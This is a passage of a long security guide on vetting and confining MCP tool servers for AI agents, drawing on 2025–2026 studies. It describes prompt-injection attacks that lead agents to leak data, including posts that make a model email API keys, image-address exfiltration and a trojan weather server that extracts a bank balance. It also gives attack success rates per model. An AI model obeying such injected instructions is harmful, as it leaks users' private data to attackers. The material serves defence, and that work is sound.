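The manager then checks whether the furniture maker may share the draft agreement. The furniture maker has promised the retailer to keep it confidential, but may show it to advisers who accept the same duty. The start-up accepts that duty in writing. If it had refused, the manager could not have sent the draft, however good the start-up's security was.

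Next, the manager picks six clauses to send, including those on liability, late delivery and termination. The comparison doesn't need the parties' names, the product list or the prices. The host replaces the names with labels. The €400,000 limit in the liability clause matters to the comparison, so the manager rewrites it as "twice the annual value of the contract" instead of removing it.

The host sends the clauses as text, so the start-up doesn't need access to the drive. The manager opens a separate account for this job and uses a token that can submit clauses but not read earlier reviews. The host allows only the comparison tool and blocks another tool that imports whole folders.

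The manager also asks how long the start-up keeps clauses, which model provider it uses, and whether it adds customers' clauses to its collection. The last question matters most, because the start-up has a commercial reason to keep them, and the manager can't verify its promise not to. An enclave would help only if an independent reviewer had confirmed that the code inside it doesn't keep the clauses or send them elsewhere.

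The manager therefore assumes that the start-up will keep the six clauses forever and that a competitor may read them. The clauses contain no names, prices or products, so they would reveal little more than what some retailer once asked of some supplier, and the manager sends them. If the agreement were to sell the whole company, the manager would ask a lawyer instead of sending any of the text to the start-up, because even a few anonymous clauses could reveal that a sale was under way.

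## Test what a server does against what it says

The furniture maker had no way to check whether the start-up kept its six clauses. A local server is easier to check because you can read its code and watch it run. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports on a tool whose description reads "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR" but whose code uploads the PDF to an outside service.

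Before testing a server, the tester should write down what its tools are supposed to do with files, the network and stored data. A PDF converter should read one document, perhaps use a temporary folder, and return text. If it does anything else, either the description is incomplete or the server has a problem. The tester also needs to check whether the sandbox blocks unwanted actions, because a server that tries to upload a document leaks nothing if the upload fails.

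### How often descriptions and code disagree

Shi and colleagues compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers. They collected the code behind each tool and asked a language model whether it matched the description and, in a separate prompt, whether it didn't. They asked both ways because a model's answer tends to follow the wording of the question, and they used a third prompt to settle any conflict between the two answers.

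The method found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.9%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Most mismatches concerned the tool's main function, and the most common kind was a description that overstated what the code did. About a quarter were undeclared side effects. These include changing files and using a lot of disk space as well as sending data to outside services, so the figure doesn't measure undeclared network use alone.

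The researchers checked 400 of the model's verdicts by hand and found that 8 of the 200 tools it had flagged were fine, while 5 of the 200 it had cleared had a mismatch. The method cleared about 15,000 tools in all, so at that rate it missed nearly 400.

A server can also expose data without making a network connection. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used automated analysis to trace private data through the code of 10,655 servers and flagged 1,317 of them (12.4%). Passwords or email addresses often ended up in logs, error messages or tool results. Shi and colleagues found a message-echoing tool that added a secret key to every reply. Blocking the server's network access would neither reveal nor prevent this, because the host passes the reply to the model.

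In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for another kind of undisclosed behaviour, advertising. In November 2026, they found that 226 of the 101,363 open remote servers that answered returned ads in their results. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labelled as sponsored, so a user who asks an agent to compare products may get a paid recommendation without knowing it.

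### Read or analyse the code

A unit converter may be short enough to read in an hour. The functions to check are those that open connections, read files, start other programs or use environment variables. A WebAssembly component's import list already shows which outside functions the code can call. An ordinary server usually depends on third-party packages, which may contain far more code than the server itself, and few people will read all of it.

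Automated scanners can cover more code, but they produce many false alarms. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, checked 294 findings from a pattern-based scanner by hand and found that 56% were correct. The scanner was right 93% of the time about dependencies without a fixed version, which a simple pattern can recognise, but only 17% of the time about command injection, where an attacker's text becomes part of a command, because a pattern can't show whether that text ever reaches the command. A scanner's report is best used as a list of places in the code to read.

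The code for some servers isn't available to read. Kraishan could obtain code for only 66% of the 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry. Published code may also leave out what happens on the operator's computers. In 22 of the 52 ad-serving local packages that Pouryousef and colleagues found, the paid links came from the operator's own backend, so the package alone couldn't show how the operator chose them.

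### Run the server with the network closed

Running a server shows what its code does, whatever language it's written in. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested both code scanning and runtime monitoring on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Their code scanner flagged only the two Python servers, because it couldn't read JavaScript. They flagged all nine by running them in a container, sending them hostile inputs, and recording their file, program and network activity from the kernel.

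That result is weaker than it looks. Five of the servers got identical risk scores, although their flaws ranged from outdated packages to malicious tools. The monitor was probably reacting to something all five did, such as starting the same runtime. The test also included no harmless servers, so it doesn't show how often the monitor would flag one.

To see what connections a tool server attempts, you can put its container on a private network with a firewall that logs and refuses each one. Docker's `--network=none` option blocks connections but doesn't record the attempts. A local name server can log the domain names the tool server looks up. The test should use only made-up documents. It should call every tool and include some bad inputs, since error reporting may run only when something fails.

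A refused connection doesn't prove bad intent. The program may be checking for updates or reporting a crash.

Some programs stop after the first refused connection and never reach the code that would send the document. A second run can let them connect to a fake service that records each request and returns a plausible answer. Zhang and colleagues' test container includes a similar interceptor, which records servers' web requests, including the parameters. Those servers could still reach real services, so for an untrusted server the interceptor should answer requests itself instead of forwarding them.

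You can test the server's sandbox without the server by running a small program of your own in it. The program should try to open a connection, look up a website name, read a file outside the permitted folder, and leave a file for the next run. Every attempt should fail. The name lookup is easy to forget, and AWS's sandbox mode failed to block it.

A server that does nothing suspicious in a test may still be unsafe. Its code may wait for a certain date, check for a real company's files before acting, or avoid harmful actions when it detects a test. This matters much less if the network also stays closed in real use, because code that waits to upload a contract will still have no connection when it tries.

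### Plant marked data

Marked dummy data is made-up information that contains a unique string. To test a PDF reader, you could put one string in the test document, another in a document the tool shouldn't open, and a third in a fake password file. You then search the tool's results, logs, leftover files and attempted requests for each string. If the test document's string appears in the result for a later document, the server is keeping data between calls.

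This test finds leaks through results, which a closed network can't reveal, and it is one of the few tests available for a hosted server. Anthropic advises running unvetted remote tools on fake data first. For example, you could give the server an email address that you use nowhere else and see whether anyone writes to it. If nobody does, you have learned little, since the operator may have stored the address without using it.

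Searching for a string fails if the server has compressed or encrypted it. A malicious program may also recognise a decoy. *PHANTOM* (2026) reports that scanners flagged 39.1% of fake credentials made from standard templates but only 13% of those tailored to a particular organisation. Realistic test documents are therefore worth the extra effort.

When an agent opens a decoy, it may be unclear whether the tool or the model caused it. *SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads. It runs the same task four times, with and without the skill, each in an ordinary environment and in one that contains a decoy. If the agent opens the decoy even without the skill, the skill isn't the cause. If a run never reaches the suspicious code, the system marks the test "unresolved" rather than marking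 the skill safe.

On one collection, SkillSentry wrongly flagged about 4% of harmless skills, compared with 43% to 54% for scanners that used a language model. The researchers didn't test MCP servers, but comparing what a server does with what it says should work too.

### Files beyond a tool's declared scope

In *My Credentials, Please*, Huang and colleagues studied file access by MCP servers and tested them with planted fake credentials. They listed 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified 4,806 that they could install and start. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could handle files although file access wasn't among their listed functions. This mismatch is only a weak warning sign, because a memory tool, for example, has a good reason to save a file.

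For each tool the researchers tested, a language model used the tool's description, settings and code to draft a list of folders it needed. The researchers put a fake credential outside those folders and an ordinary file inside them. They then tried to make the tool return the credential, with and without a sandbox.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Servers listed | 21,097 |
| Servers with results from code analysis | 4,292 |
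| Servers with at least one possible flaw | 2,818 |
| Cases confirmed by running the tool | 150 |

The 150 cases are tools, not servers. The researchers ran only selected candidates, so the table doesn't give a false-alarm rate. In 136 cases, the tool's response contained the exact text of the fake credential. A plain file path was enough in 144 cases, while the other six needed the path inside a valid document or image file.

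These tools failed to check a path that an attacker could supply through the model, but they weren't necessarily malicious. The researchers reported 13 more findings to developers, including two in the Anthropic Git server mentioned earlier. One flaw let a caller add a file from outside the project to the list of pending changes and then read it by asking to see those changes.

The method mostly detects files that a tool reads and returns, so it can miss a tool that silently changes or deletes one. The researchers also didn't measure how often the model set a tool's boundary incorrectly. If the model left out a folder the tool needs, the method would count legitimate access to that folder as a flaw.

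### Combine code analysis with a sandbox for each call

Code analysis can find the kinds of things a tool might do, but not which file the model will name in a particular call. A sandbox can check the file name, but it usually applies the same rules to the whole server. A group at Brown University combined code analysis with sandboxing in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

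Their example is a tool that writes text to a file. Its description mentions nothing else, but the code also sends the tool's name and the length of the text to a metrics service. That may be harmless for an open-source project, but a company working on secret code may not want it. The researchers added this hidden reporting to a real MCP server for programmers, imitating a leak in the agent software OpenClaw.

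The system works as follows:

1. An automatic analysis follows the code from each tool to every function that touches files or the network. It produces a short summary of effects, which the researchers call a synopsis. For the file writer, the synopsis shows that the text can affect both a file and a network message.
2. The user's client compares the synopsis with a policy. The policy might allow writing only in the project folder and forbid network use when the data is sensitive. The analysis can't predict the file path, so without a further check the client would have to reject every write.
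3. The tool's author replaces the ordinary file-writing function with a sandboxed version from a library. This version takes the policy for the current call as an extra argument and refuses any path outside the permitted folder. The client supplies the policy, so the model can't change it.
4. A second analysis checks that the tool's effects go through these small sandboxes and that the tool's code can't alter the policy on the way.

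If the author leaves the metrics call outside a sandbox, the call remains in the synopsis, so the client blocks the tool whenever the policy forbids network use. When a tool starts another program, such as Git, the system holds that program's file changes in a temporary area and checks them when the program exits. A proxy limits which websites the program can contact.

Adam and colleagues tested three scenarios, each with an intended version and a harmful one:

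- **Saving a key:** A developer asks the agent to save an API key in the project folder and add instructions to a personal settings file. In the harmful version, the model guesses the wrong folder.
- **Confidential code:** A developer edits open-source and secret code through the same server. In the harmful version, the server contains the hidden metrics reporting.
- **Publishing a project:** The agent copies a configuration file into a project and later publishes the project on GitHub. The file contains only a debugging setting in the intended version and a secret key in the harmful one.

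The researchers recorded sessions with two Claude Haiku models and replayed the same messages under four setups, so any difference in the results came from the protection and not from the models' choices.

| Setup | Saving a key | Confidential code | Publishing a project | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Allowed both | Allowed both | Allowed both | 3 of 6 |
| One sandbox for the server | Blocked both | Allowed both | Allowed both | 3 of 6 |
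| Code analysis only | Blocked both | Blocked only the harmful version | Blocked only the harmful version | 5 of 6 |
| Combined method | Blocked only the harmful version | Blocked only the harmful version | Blocked only the harmful version | 6 of 6 |

Six cases chosen by the system's designers can show that the method works, but not how often it would. The comparison also somewhat understates what ordinary sandboxes can do. The only sandbox tested was Anthropic's runtime, with fixed rules that left the network open, so it couldn't stop the server from sending metrics. A host could stop this by running the file-writing tool in a separate copy of the server without network access, which would require no changes from the server's author. The combined method is more useful for a tool such as Git, which needs the network for some calls but should be denied it, or denied certain files, for others.

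The prototype analyses only Rust. Adam and colleagues expect Python and JavaScript to be much harder to analyse reliably, yet Huang and colleagues report that 97% of the servers they got running used Python or Node, a JavaScript runtime. The test also assumed that a correct policy already existed for each request, but in practice a person or another model would have to write it.

The tool's author has to add the sandboxes. The researchers designed the system for careless or confused authors, who might add them if clients kept rejecting their tools. When the server runs on someone else's computer, the user also needs hardware attestation to know that it is running the code that was analysed.

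### Repeat the tests when the server changes

Test results apply only to the version tested, and MCP servers change often. Kraishan found that 51.1% of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their description, packages or remote address. For 40.6%, at least one change altered the description or destination but kept the same identifiers. In 370 cases, the remote address moved to a different host, though Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. Half of the servers that changed made their first change within a day.

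The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so these figures leave out changes to the tools themselves. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) reports that developers had modified or deprecated 54.6% of servers' original tools by the latest version.

Keeping the test documents, the expected results and a list of known connection attempts lets a script repeat the tests on each new version before anyone changes the pinned digest. The script should report any new tools, arguments, files and addresses. For an email tool, the fake service should also record every recipient. Such a test would probably have exposed the hidden BCC in `postmark-mcp`, even though the package had behaved well for 15 versions.

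*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed an MCP registry for 89 days and found that retesting only the servers that have changed before misses too many changed descriptions. The study recommends tying each approval to the exact content reviewed and also checking all servers periodically.

A pinned server can still behave differently if it relies on an outside service. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated the same tool calls over 77 days. One measure of change in service-side behaviour rose from 0.10 after a day to its maximum of 1.00 after 55 days, while the version pin showed no change. A file tool gave a different answer on day 69 only because something had changed on the test computer, so a difference is a reason to investigate before blaming the server's author.

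A server's address can also pass to a new owner. The security company Ox Security surveyed 5,095 server hostnames and found that more than 2% no longer led anywhere (Muncaster, 2026, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*). Some were for sale, so a stranger could buy one and impersonate the server that had used it.

### What isolation hides from security software

A virtual machine that confines a malicious server also hides it from a company's security software, as Anthropic's customers found with Claude Cowork. Linux containers on a Mac have the same problem because they run inside a virtual machine.

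The host's log of tool calls and a proxy's log of connections can make some of the server's behavior visible again. For a closed tool in a fresh instance, the host's log records everything the server sends back, but after an attack, investigators would also want to know which files the server opened and which programs it started.

Monitoring software inside the virtual machine could record those details, but a server that took control of the machine could switch that software off. The company could instead test the server in a container on a Linux computer, where the security software can watch it, and then run the same image in a microVM for real work. This helps the company choose its servers but doesn't monitor them live.

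Logs of tool calls contain the user's data, so they need the same protection as the original documents. An attack can also look like ordinary work in these logs. Anthropic notes that when a tool's result tricks an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

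## Check what the tools can do in combination

A tool server can do exactly what its description says and still contribute to a leak, because the model can pass its data to another server. Once each tool has passed its own tests, you also need to check the whole set of tools that an agent can use in one session.

### Three properties that together allow theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) argues that an attacker can steal data through any agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally. Untrusted content means text or images that an attacker could have created, such as a web page or an incoming email.

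The attack relies on prompt injection, which works because the model can't reliably tell which instructions in its context came from the user.

The attacker needs all three properties to steal data. If the agent has no private data, the attacker may take control of it but will find nothing worth stealing. If the agent reads only trusted text, the attacker has no way to give it instructions, unless the user pastes in a harmful prompt, as the Anthropic employee did. If the agent has no outward channel, the model may obey the attacker and collect every password on the disk, but only the user will see them.

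A stranger's tool server, even a confined unit converter, also counts as untrusted content, because its author controls its descriptions and results.

Willison lists more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Slack, in which researchers found this kind of flaw between 2023 and 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by closing the outward channel. Someone who connects MCP servers from several authors can't count on such a fix, because no single vendor is responsible for the combination.

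### How ordinary tools supply the properties separately

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes a user whose agent can search a social network, read local files and send email. The user asks for recent posts about a conference. One post contains instructions addressed to AI assistants. The model follows them, reads a configuration file that contains API keys, and emails the contents to the attacker, while the user sees only the posts.

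None of the three servers is malicious or faulty, and the attacker doesn't have to break into any of them. Separate tests would show that the file reader returns files only to the host and that the email tool has no hidden recipients.

Sometimes a single server supplies everything an attacker needs. Willison's example is GitHub's official MCP server, which could read issues that anyone can file, read private projects, and publish proposed changes where an attacker could see them.

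In *Agent Smith in Action*, Zha, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for harmful combinations of tools within single servers. They collected 10,121 MCP servers with 90,200 tools between April and July 2025. They used a language model to propose which tools could pass data to another tool or create the conditions it needs, and fixed rules to remove implausible chains. The system produced 27,123 reports of possible flaws, of which 8,422 (31%) involved a chain of tools.

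Most of those reports remain unconfirmed, but the researchers tested all 150 that came from a sample of 100 servers. Of the 20 reported chains, 19 worked. When the researchers ran only the last tool in each of those 19 chains, the harmful effect never occurred. Three existing scanners, which examine tools one at a time, reported no chains on the same servers. The 19 chains came from only nine servers, and none of the 20 came from a server with 50 or more tools, so the success rate may differ for large servers.

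One confirmed attack chain used a browser server with separate tools for opening pages, clicking and uploading files. An attacker's website could lead the agent to open a page, click its upload button and send a file from the user's disk. The server's vendor first said the problem was outside its security scope, but fixed it about two weeks later.

### Mark every tool, then combine the marks

You can check a set of tools with a short table:

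1. List every tool the model can call during the session, including the host's own tools. Add a row for the host itself, because it displays the model's answers.
2. Mark each row that can give the model private data. Include uploaded documents and anything the host remembers from earlier conversations.
3. Mark each row that can bring in text from someone the user doesn't trust.
4. Mark each row that could get data to an outsider. Fixed-destination and open-destination tools both get this mark.
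5. Combine the rows. If all three columns have at least one mark, an attacker may be able to steal data.
6. Clear one column by removing or restricting the tools marked in it, or move those tools to a separate session.

The marks should reflect everything a tool can do, including uses its author didn't intend. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools were blocked from opening a file of credentials, but the model opened it with the command-line tool.

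A trustworthy server can still return untrusted text. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes a malware check but loads a project file containing injected instructions. Most useful tools read something that other people wrote, so the untrusted-content column is hard to leave blank.

Storage can also connect one session to another. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction saved in an agent's memory or working folder reloads each time the agent starts. An agent that reads the web on Monday and saves notes could bring an attacker's text into Tuesday's work on private files, so the notes should stay marked as untrusted.

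### Example: five servers without network access

Suppose Ana manages rented flats and connects her agent to five local servers, each in a container without network access. They read PDFs, search a saved copy of her mailbox, look up tenants' records, calculate rent and fill in letter templates. She expects the outward column to be empty.

| Part of the session | Private data | Untrusted content | Outward channel |
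|---|---|---|---|
| PDF reader | Yes, leases | Yes, applicants send PDFs | No |
| Mailbox search | Yes | Yes, anyone can email Ana | No |
| Tenant records | Yes | Yes, applicants fill in a form | No |
| Rent calculator | No | No, the host accepts only a number | No |
| Letter templates | No | Yes, the server's author wrote them | No |
| Host | Yes, the conversation | No | Yes, it loads images |
| Whole session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

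Data can leave through Ana's host, which fetches an image when the model's answer contains its address, so that it can display it. If that address includes a tenant's bank details, the request sends them to whoever runs the website. An applicant could cause this with a PDF that contains hidden instructions for the model. Ana might notice a broken image in the answer, or she might not notice anything.

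Researchers have found this flaw in commercial products. Willison reports that in 2025 Noma Security submitted instructions through a public web form and used an image address to extract customer data from Salesforce's AgentForce. Salesforce allowed images only from listed domains, but the registration for one of them had expired, so the researchers registered it themselves. The Copilot Cowork flaw mentioned earlier also relied on images, which loaded when the user opened the agent's message.

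Ana can clear the outward column by having the host block remote images and show links as plain text. A link is less dangerous than an image because it sends data only if someone clicks it. Clearing either of the other columns would limit the agent much more, because it would lose access to either tenants' records or their letters.

Later, Ana wants a web-search tool to compare local rents, which would put a mark back in the outward column. She can run it in a separate session with none of her private data and copy the results into her main session. The results may contain injected instructions, but the main session has no way to send anything out. She shouldn't copy a tenant's letter into the search session, which could leak it.

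### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

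Changing state means altering something outside the model, for example by deleting a file or making a payment. If an agent needs all three properties, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should find another reliable check. Meta acknowledges that people may approve a warning without thinking, and the low refusal rate in Anthropic's August test supports that concern.

Meta drew on Willison's argument and on a 2019 rule for the developers of Chromium, the open-source browser behind Google Chrome. The rule, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*, allows code to have no more than two of the following: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

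Meta's main example is an email assistant, which could satisfy the rule by reading messages only from trusted senders or by working in a test environment with no real mail. It could also read everything but send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also change its properties during a session, provided it can't complete the attack. For example, it could browse the web first and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. Ana's two sessions have the same effect.

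Because C includes changing state, the rule covers sabotage as well as theft. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, praised this but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that reads untrusted text and can change state may do harm without seeing private data. For example, an injected instruction could make it deface a public website it has permission to edit.

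Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, also replied that B covers any system that matters, whether or not its contents are private. On this reading, permission to edit the website counts as B, and an agent without B can change only unimportant things, such as files in a sandbox.

The reply makes the rule consistent but harder to apply, because someone has to decide which systems matter. Willison's three properties are easier to mark and enough to prevent theft through the model. To prevent damage as well, you can add a column for tools that change something and ask what an injected instruction could do with each.

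Any two of the properties can still leave some risk of damage. After Ana's host stops loading images, an injected instruction could still make the model misstate a tenant's notice period. A malicious tool server can steal data with only two properties. `postmark-mcp` had access to private email and a connection to the outside, and its own code stole the email without any injected text. Checking combinations therefore doesn't replace confining each server.

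### A census of 12,230 tools

Zhao and colleagues measured how often published tools have each of the three properties. They took 1,360 servers from two MCP directories and a list on GitHub, choosing ones that a user can start with a single command. These servers offered 12,230 tools.

A language model first read the tools' names, descriptions and arguments, and three human reviewers checked its judgments. This stage flagged 5,666 tools (46%) as potentially having at least one property. The researchers then tried to run the flagged tools in Cursor, a programming application that can act as an MCP host. Where possible, they planted made-up secrets and controlled web pages so they could tell from the logs whether a tool had read or sent them. They confirmed at least one property in 1,062 tools (8.7% of the total).

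| What the tool could do | Confirmed tools |
|---|---|
| Only bring in outside text | 472 |
| Only read private data | 391 |
| Only send data out | 180 |
| Bring in outside text and read private data | 9 |
| Read private data and send data out | 4 |
| Bring in outside text and send data out | 4 |
| All three | 2 |

The tools included 487 that brought in outside text, 406 that read private data and 190 that sent data out, with some tools in more than one group. A reviewer who checked tools one at a time and rejected only those in all three groups would reject two. One of those two runs any command the model writes, so it can fetch a page, read a file and upload it.

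The 4,604 flagged tools that the researchers didn't confirm may still be harmful. About 30% of the servers needed accounts with outside services that the researchers couldn't easily open, for example because they required a credit card or a company login. Others needed a database or desktop application that was impractical to set up at scale, and some didn't run reliably even with the correct settings. A tool's description can also overstate what its code does.

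The true number is therefore probably between 1,062 and 5,666. The census may undercount sending tools in particular, because a tool that posts to a company's chat service needs an account there, while one that reads local files usually doesn't.

Confirmed tools appeared on 370 servers (27.2%), 82 of which had at least 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Different kinds of servers tend to have different marks. About 37% of the email and communication servers had a confirmed sending tool, and 29% of the development and testing servers could read private data. Users often want both kinds of server in the same session.

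### Tests of complete chains

Zhao and colleagues next tested whether an attacker could make an agent use the tools together. They built ten chains, each with one tool to bring in text, one to read private data and one to send data out. Nine chains combined randomly chosen tools from different servers, and the tenth used a single Microsoft 365 server. In each trial, the agent received an ordinary request that led it to a page or message containing the researchers' instructions.

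Nine of the ten chains leaked data in at least one of their ten trials. Data leaked in 36 of the 100 trials overall, and three chains leaked in six to eight trials each. The one chain that never leaked data combined web pages, work plans and a music collection. The researchers concluded that a model is less likely to combine tools that have little to do with each other.

The researchers had turned off approval prompts, so these rates show what an agent would do unattended. Many users do the same. Zhao and colleagues cite usage data in which about 20% of new users and more than 40% of experienced ones approved everything automatically.

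In another experiment, the researchers tested one chain of popular tools that fetch web pages, read files and send Gmail messages. They tried three versions of the attacker's instructions, five times each, in up to five hosts. They compared six named models and Cursor's automatic setting, which chooses a model for the user.

| Model | Attempts that leaked data |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 75 |
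| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 (15%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 (16%) |
| Cursor's automatic setting | 9 of 15 (60%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 (71%) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 of 60 (75%) |

Five of the seven models leaked data at least once. The model made the largest difference, but the host mattered too, since nine of GPT-4.1's 12 leaks happened in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked no data in these tests, but the researchers tried only three versions of one attack and did not adapt them to the models' responses.

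### How well current models resist

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist prompt injection much better. Anthropic reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, and that 5–6% of attacks succeeded within 100 attempts when the attacker could learn from earlier failures. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

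The same model can resist attacks well in one setting and badly in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public test in which strangers were invited to email an assistant running on Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret file. More than 2,000 people sent over 6,000 emails, and none got the secret. The result is encouraging because the assistant had only a short security prompt. But it was also instructed not to reply to emails, and after about 500 of them it inferred that it was probably in a security exercise.

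The best recent result comes from a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, and no attack succeeded. Willison welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a few weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger broke through auto mode in roughly 60–80% of attempts on a small sample. He arranged a website and its files so that the model ended up running his code through its own sensible steps, without ever being asked to do anything harmful. Repeating 72 known scenarios ten times does little to measure the risk from a different kind of attack.

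Earlier defences also looked much stronger before researchers adapted their attacks to them. Willison summarises *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere defeated 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although the attack success rates originally reported for most were near zero.

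OpenAI has had a similar problem. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that the company's latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, which no longer reveal much. The company trained a model called GPT-Red to find new weaknesses. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to instructions hidden in outside content. The companies used different tests, so this score doesn't show that GPT-6 Sol is weaker than Opus 4.7.

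PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider it tested, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a reason to emphasise such attacks, but its results match Rehberger's finding that a determined attacker can still get through.

A user can rely less on the model when an attacker gets more attempts. If Ana asks about one web page, the attacker usually gets one attempt. If her agent automatically reads every incoming email, an attacker can easily send 100 different messages. For that agent, she should clear one of the three columns even if it runs on the most resistant model available.

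## Control the data that the model carries between tools

Ana has to read an applicant's email to answer it, and she needs an outward channel to send the answer. If the answer also depends on her tenants' records, the session has everything an attacker needs, and she can't remove any of it. The model then carries data from one tool to another, which raises a serious objection to confining tool servers at all.

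The objection is that confining the tool that holds the data seems to achieve little, because an attacker can have the model copy the data into a call to an unconfined tool. The attacker can do this because the model reads every tool's output and writes every tool's input, and text in an output can steer what it writes.

### Do the premises hold?

In most hosts today, the model reads every tool output. Cloudflare's *Code Mode* explains that in ordinary tool calling, each result passes through the model only so that the model can copy it into the next call. A host can instead store the result and show the model only a name for it, such as `emails_1`. When the model writes that name in an argument, the host substitutes the real text.

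The model also usually writes the arguments, but the host makes the call. That part of the host is an ordinary program, as Adam and colleagues point out, so it behaves the same way however persuasive the injected text is. It can refuse a call or fill in an argument itself, such as the fixed recipient of the nightly sales report.

The premise about steering is the hardest to dispute. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attacks against each of five models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks in their benchmark, since a large public competition found successful attacks against every leading model it included.

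The objection therefore holds for an agent with an ordinary host. But that doesn't mean confinement achieves little, because an unconfined server can also leak data without the model's help.

### Ten servers, two with outward channels

Suppose an agent uses ten local servers, and only the email and web search servers need to communicate with the outside. If all ten run with the user's permissions, each can send whatever it receives directly to its author. Any of the 45 pairs of servers can also exchange data through a local connection or a shared file. None of this traffic passes through the host, so checking tool calls would leave most of the routes open.

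If the user confines the other eight servers, they can pass data only to the host, in their results. If the host also blocks remote images, the text of a lease that the PDF reader has opened can leave only in a call from the host to email or search. The host can log and check that call before sending it. Email and search are the only pair of the 45 that might still exchange data directly, and a narrow allowlist for each can prevent that.

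The host has to check the data before the call because a server that can send data out can misuse anything it receives, as `postmark-mcp` did. The calculator and the PDF reader can't send data out, so the host has fewer calls to check and can apply its strictest rules to email and search alone.

Checking the model's calls also depends on confining the tool servers. Adam and colleagues note that systems tracking data in the model's context mainly guard against prompt injection and don't control what a tool's code does. A host could block every suspicious email, but an unconfined PDF reader could still upload the same lease.

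### Which step would confinement have stopped?

In *Trivial Trojans*, Croce and South (2025) built an attack that used the model in this way. They took the example weather server from MCP's documentation and added fewer than 25 lines of code. The new code included a tool called `send_research_data`, which posted its input to webhook.site, a free website that displays incoming requests. It also included a prompt template for personalised weather advice that told the model to look up the user's bank balance, supposedly to decide whether to suggest a taxi or public transport.

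One of the researchers connected this server to Claude Desktop, along with a legitimate server for a personal account at Monzo, a British bank. When the researcher chose the weather prompt, the model fetched the balance, £1,469.36, and passed it to the weather server with the user's location and the time. The weather server sent it all to the website. The setup took less than two hours.

| Step | Would confining the weather server stop it? |
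|---|---|
| The weather server supplies misleading instructions | No |
| The model asks the bank server for the balance | No |
| The model passes the balance to the weather server | No |
| The weather server posts the balance to webhook.site | Yes, if it may contact only its weather service |

Claude Desktop asked for approval before each call, and the researcher approved them all. The experiment therefore shows that the route exists, but not how many users would approve the calls.

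An allowlist would have stopped this attack at the last step, but two small changes would get around it. The attacker could run the weather service, so that the permitted address was their own. They could also use the template to instruct the model to email the balance with another server's tool. To stop either version, the host needs a rule about the data itself, such as one that keeps anything from the bank server out of calls to the weather server. Croce and South similarly recommend letting users mark a server as sensitive and restrict which other servers can work with it.

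### Label results by what went into them

Even a confined PDF reader could hide instructions or a tenant's bank details in its result, much as the statistics package could hide salaries in a chart. The host can't reliably find such hidden content by searching the result's text.

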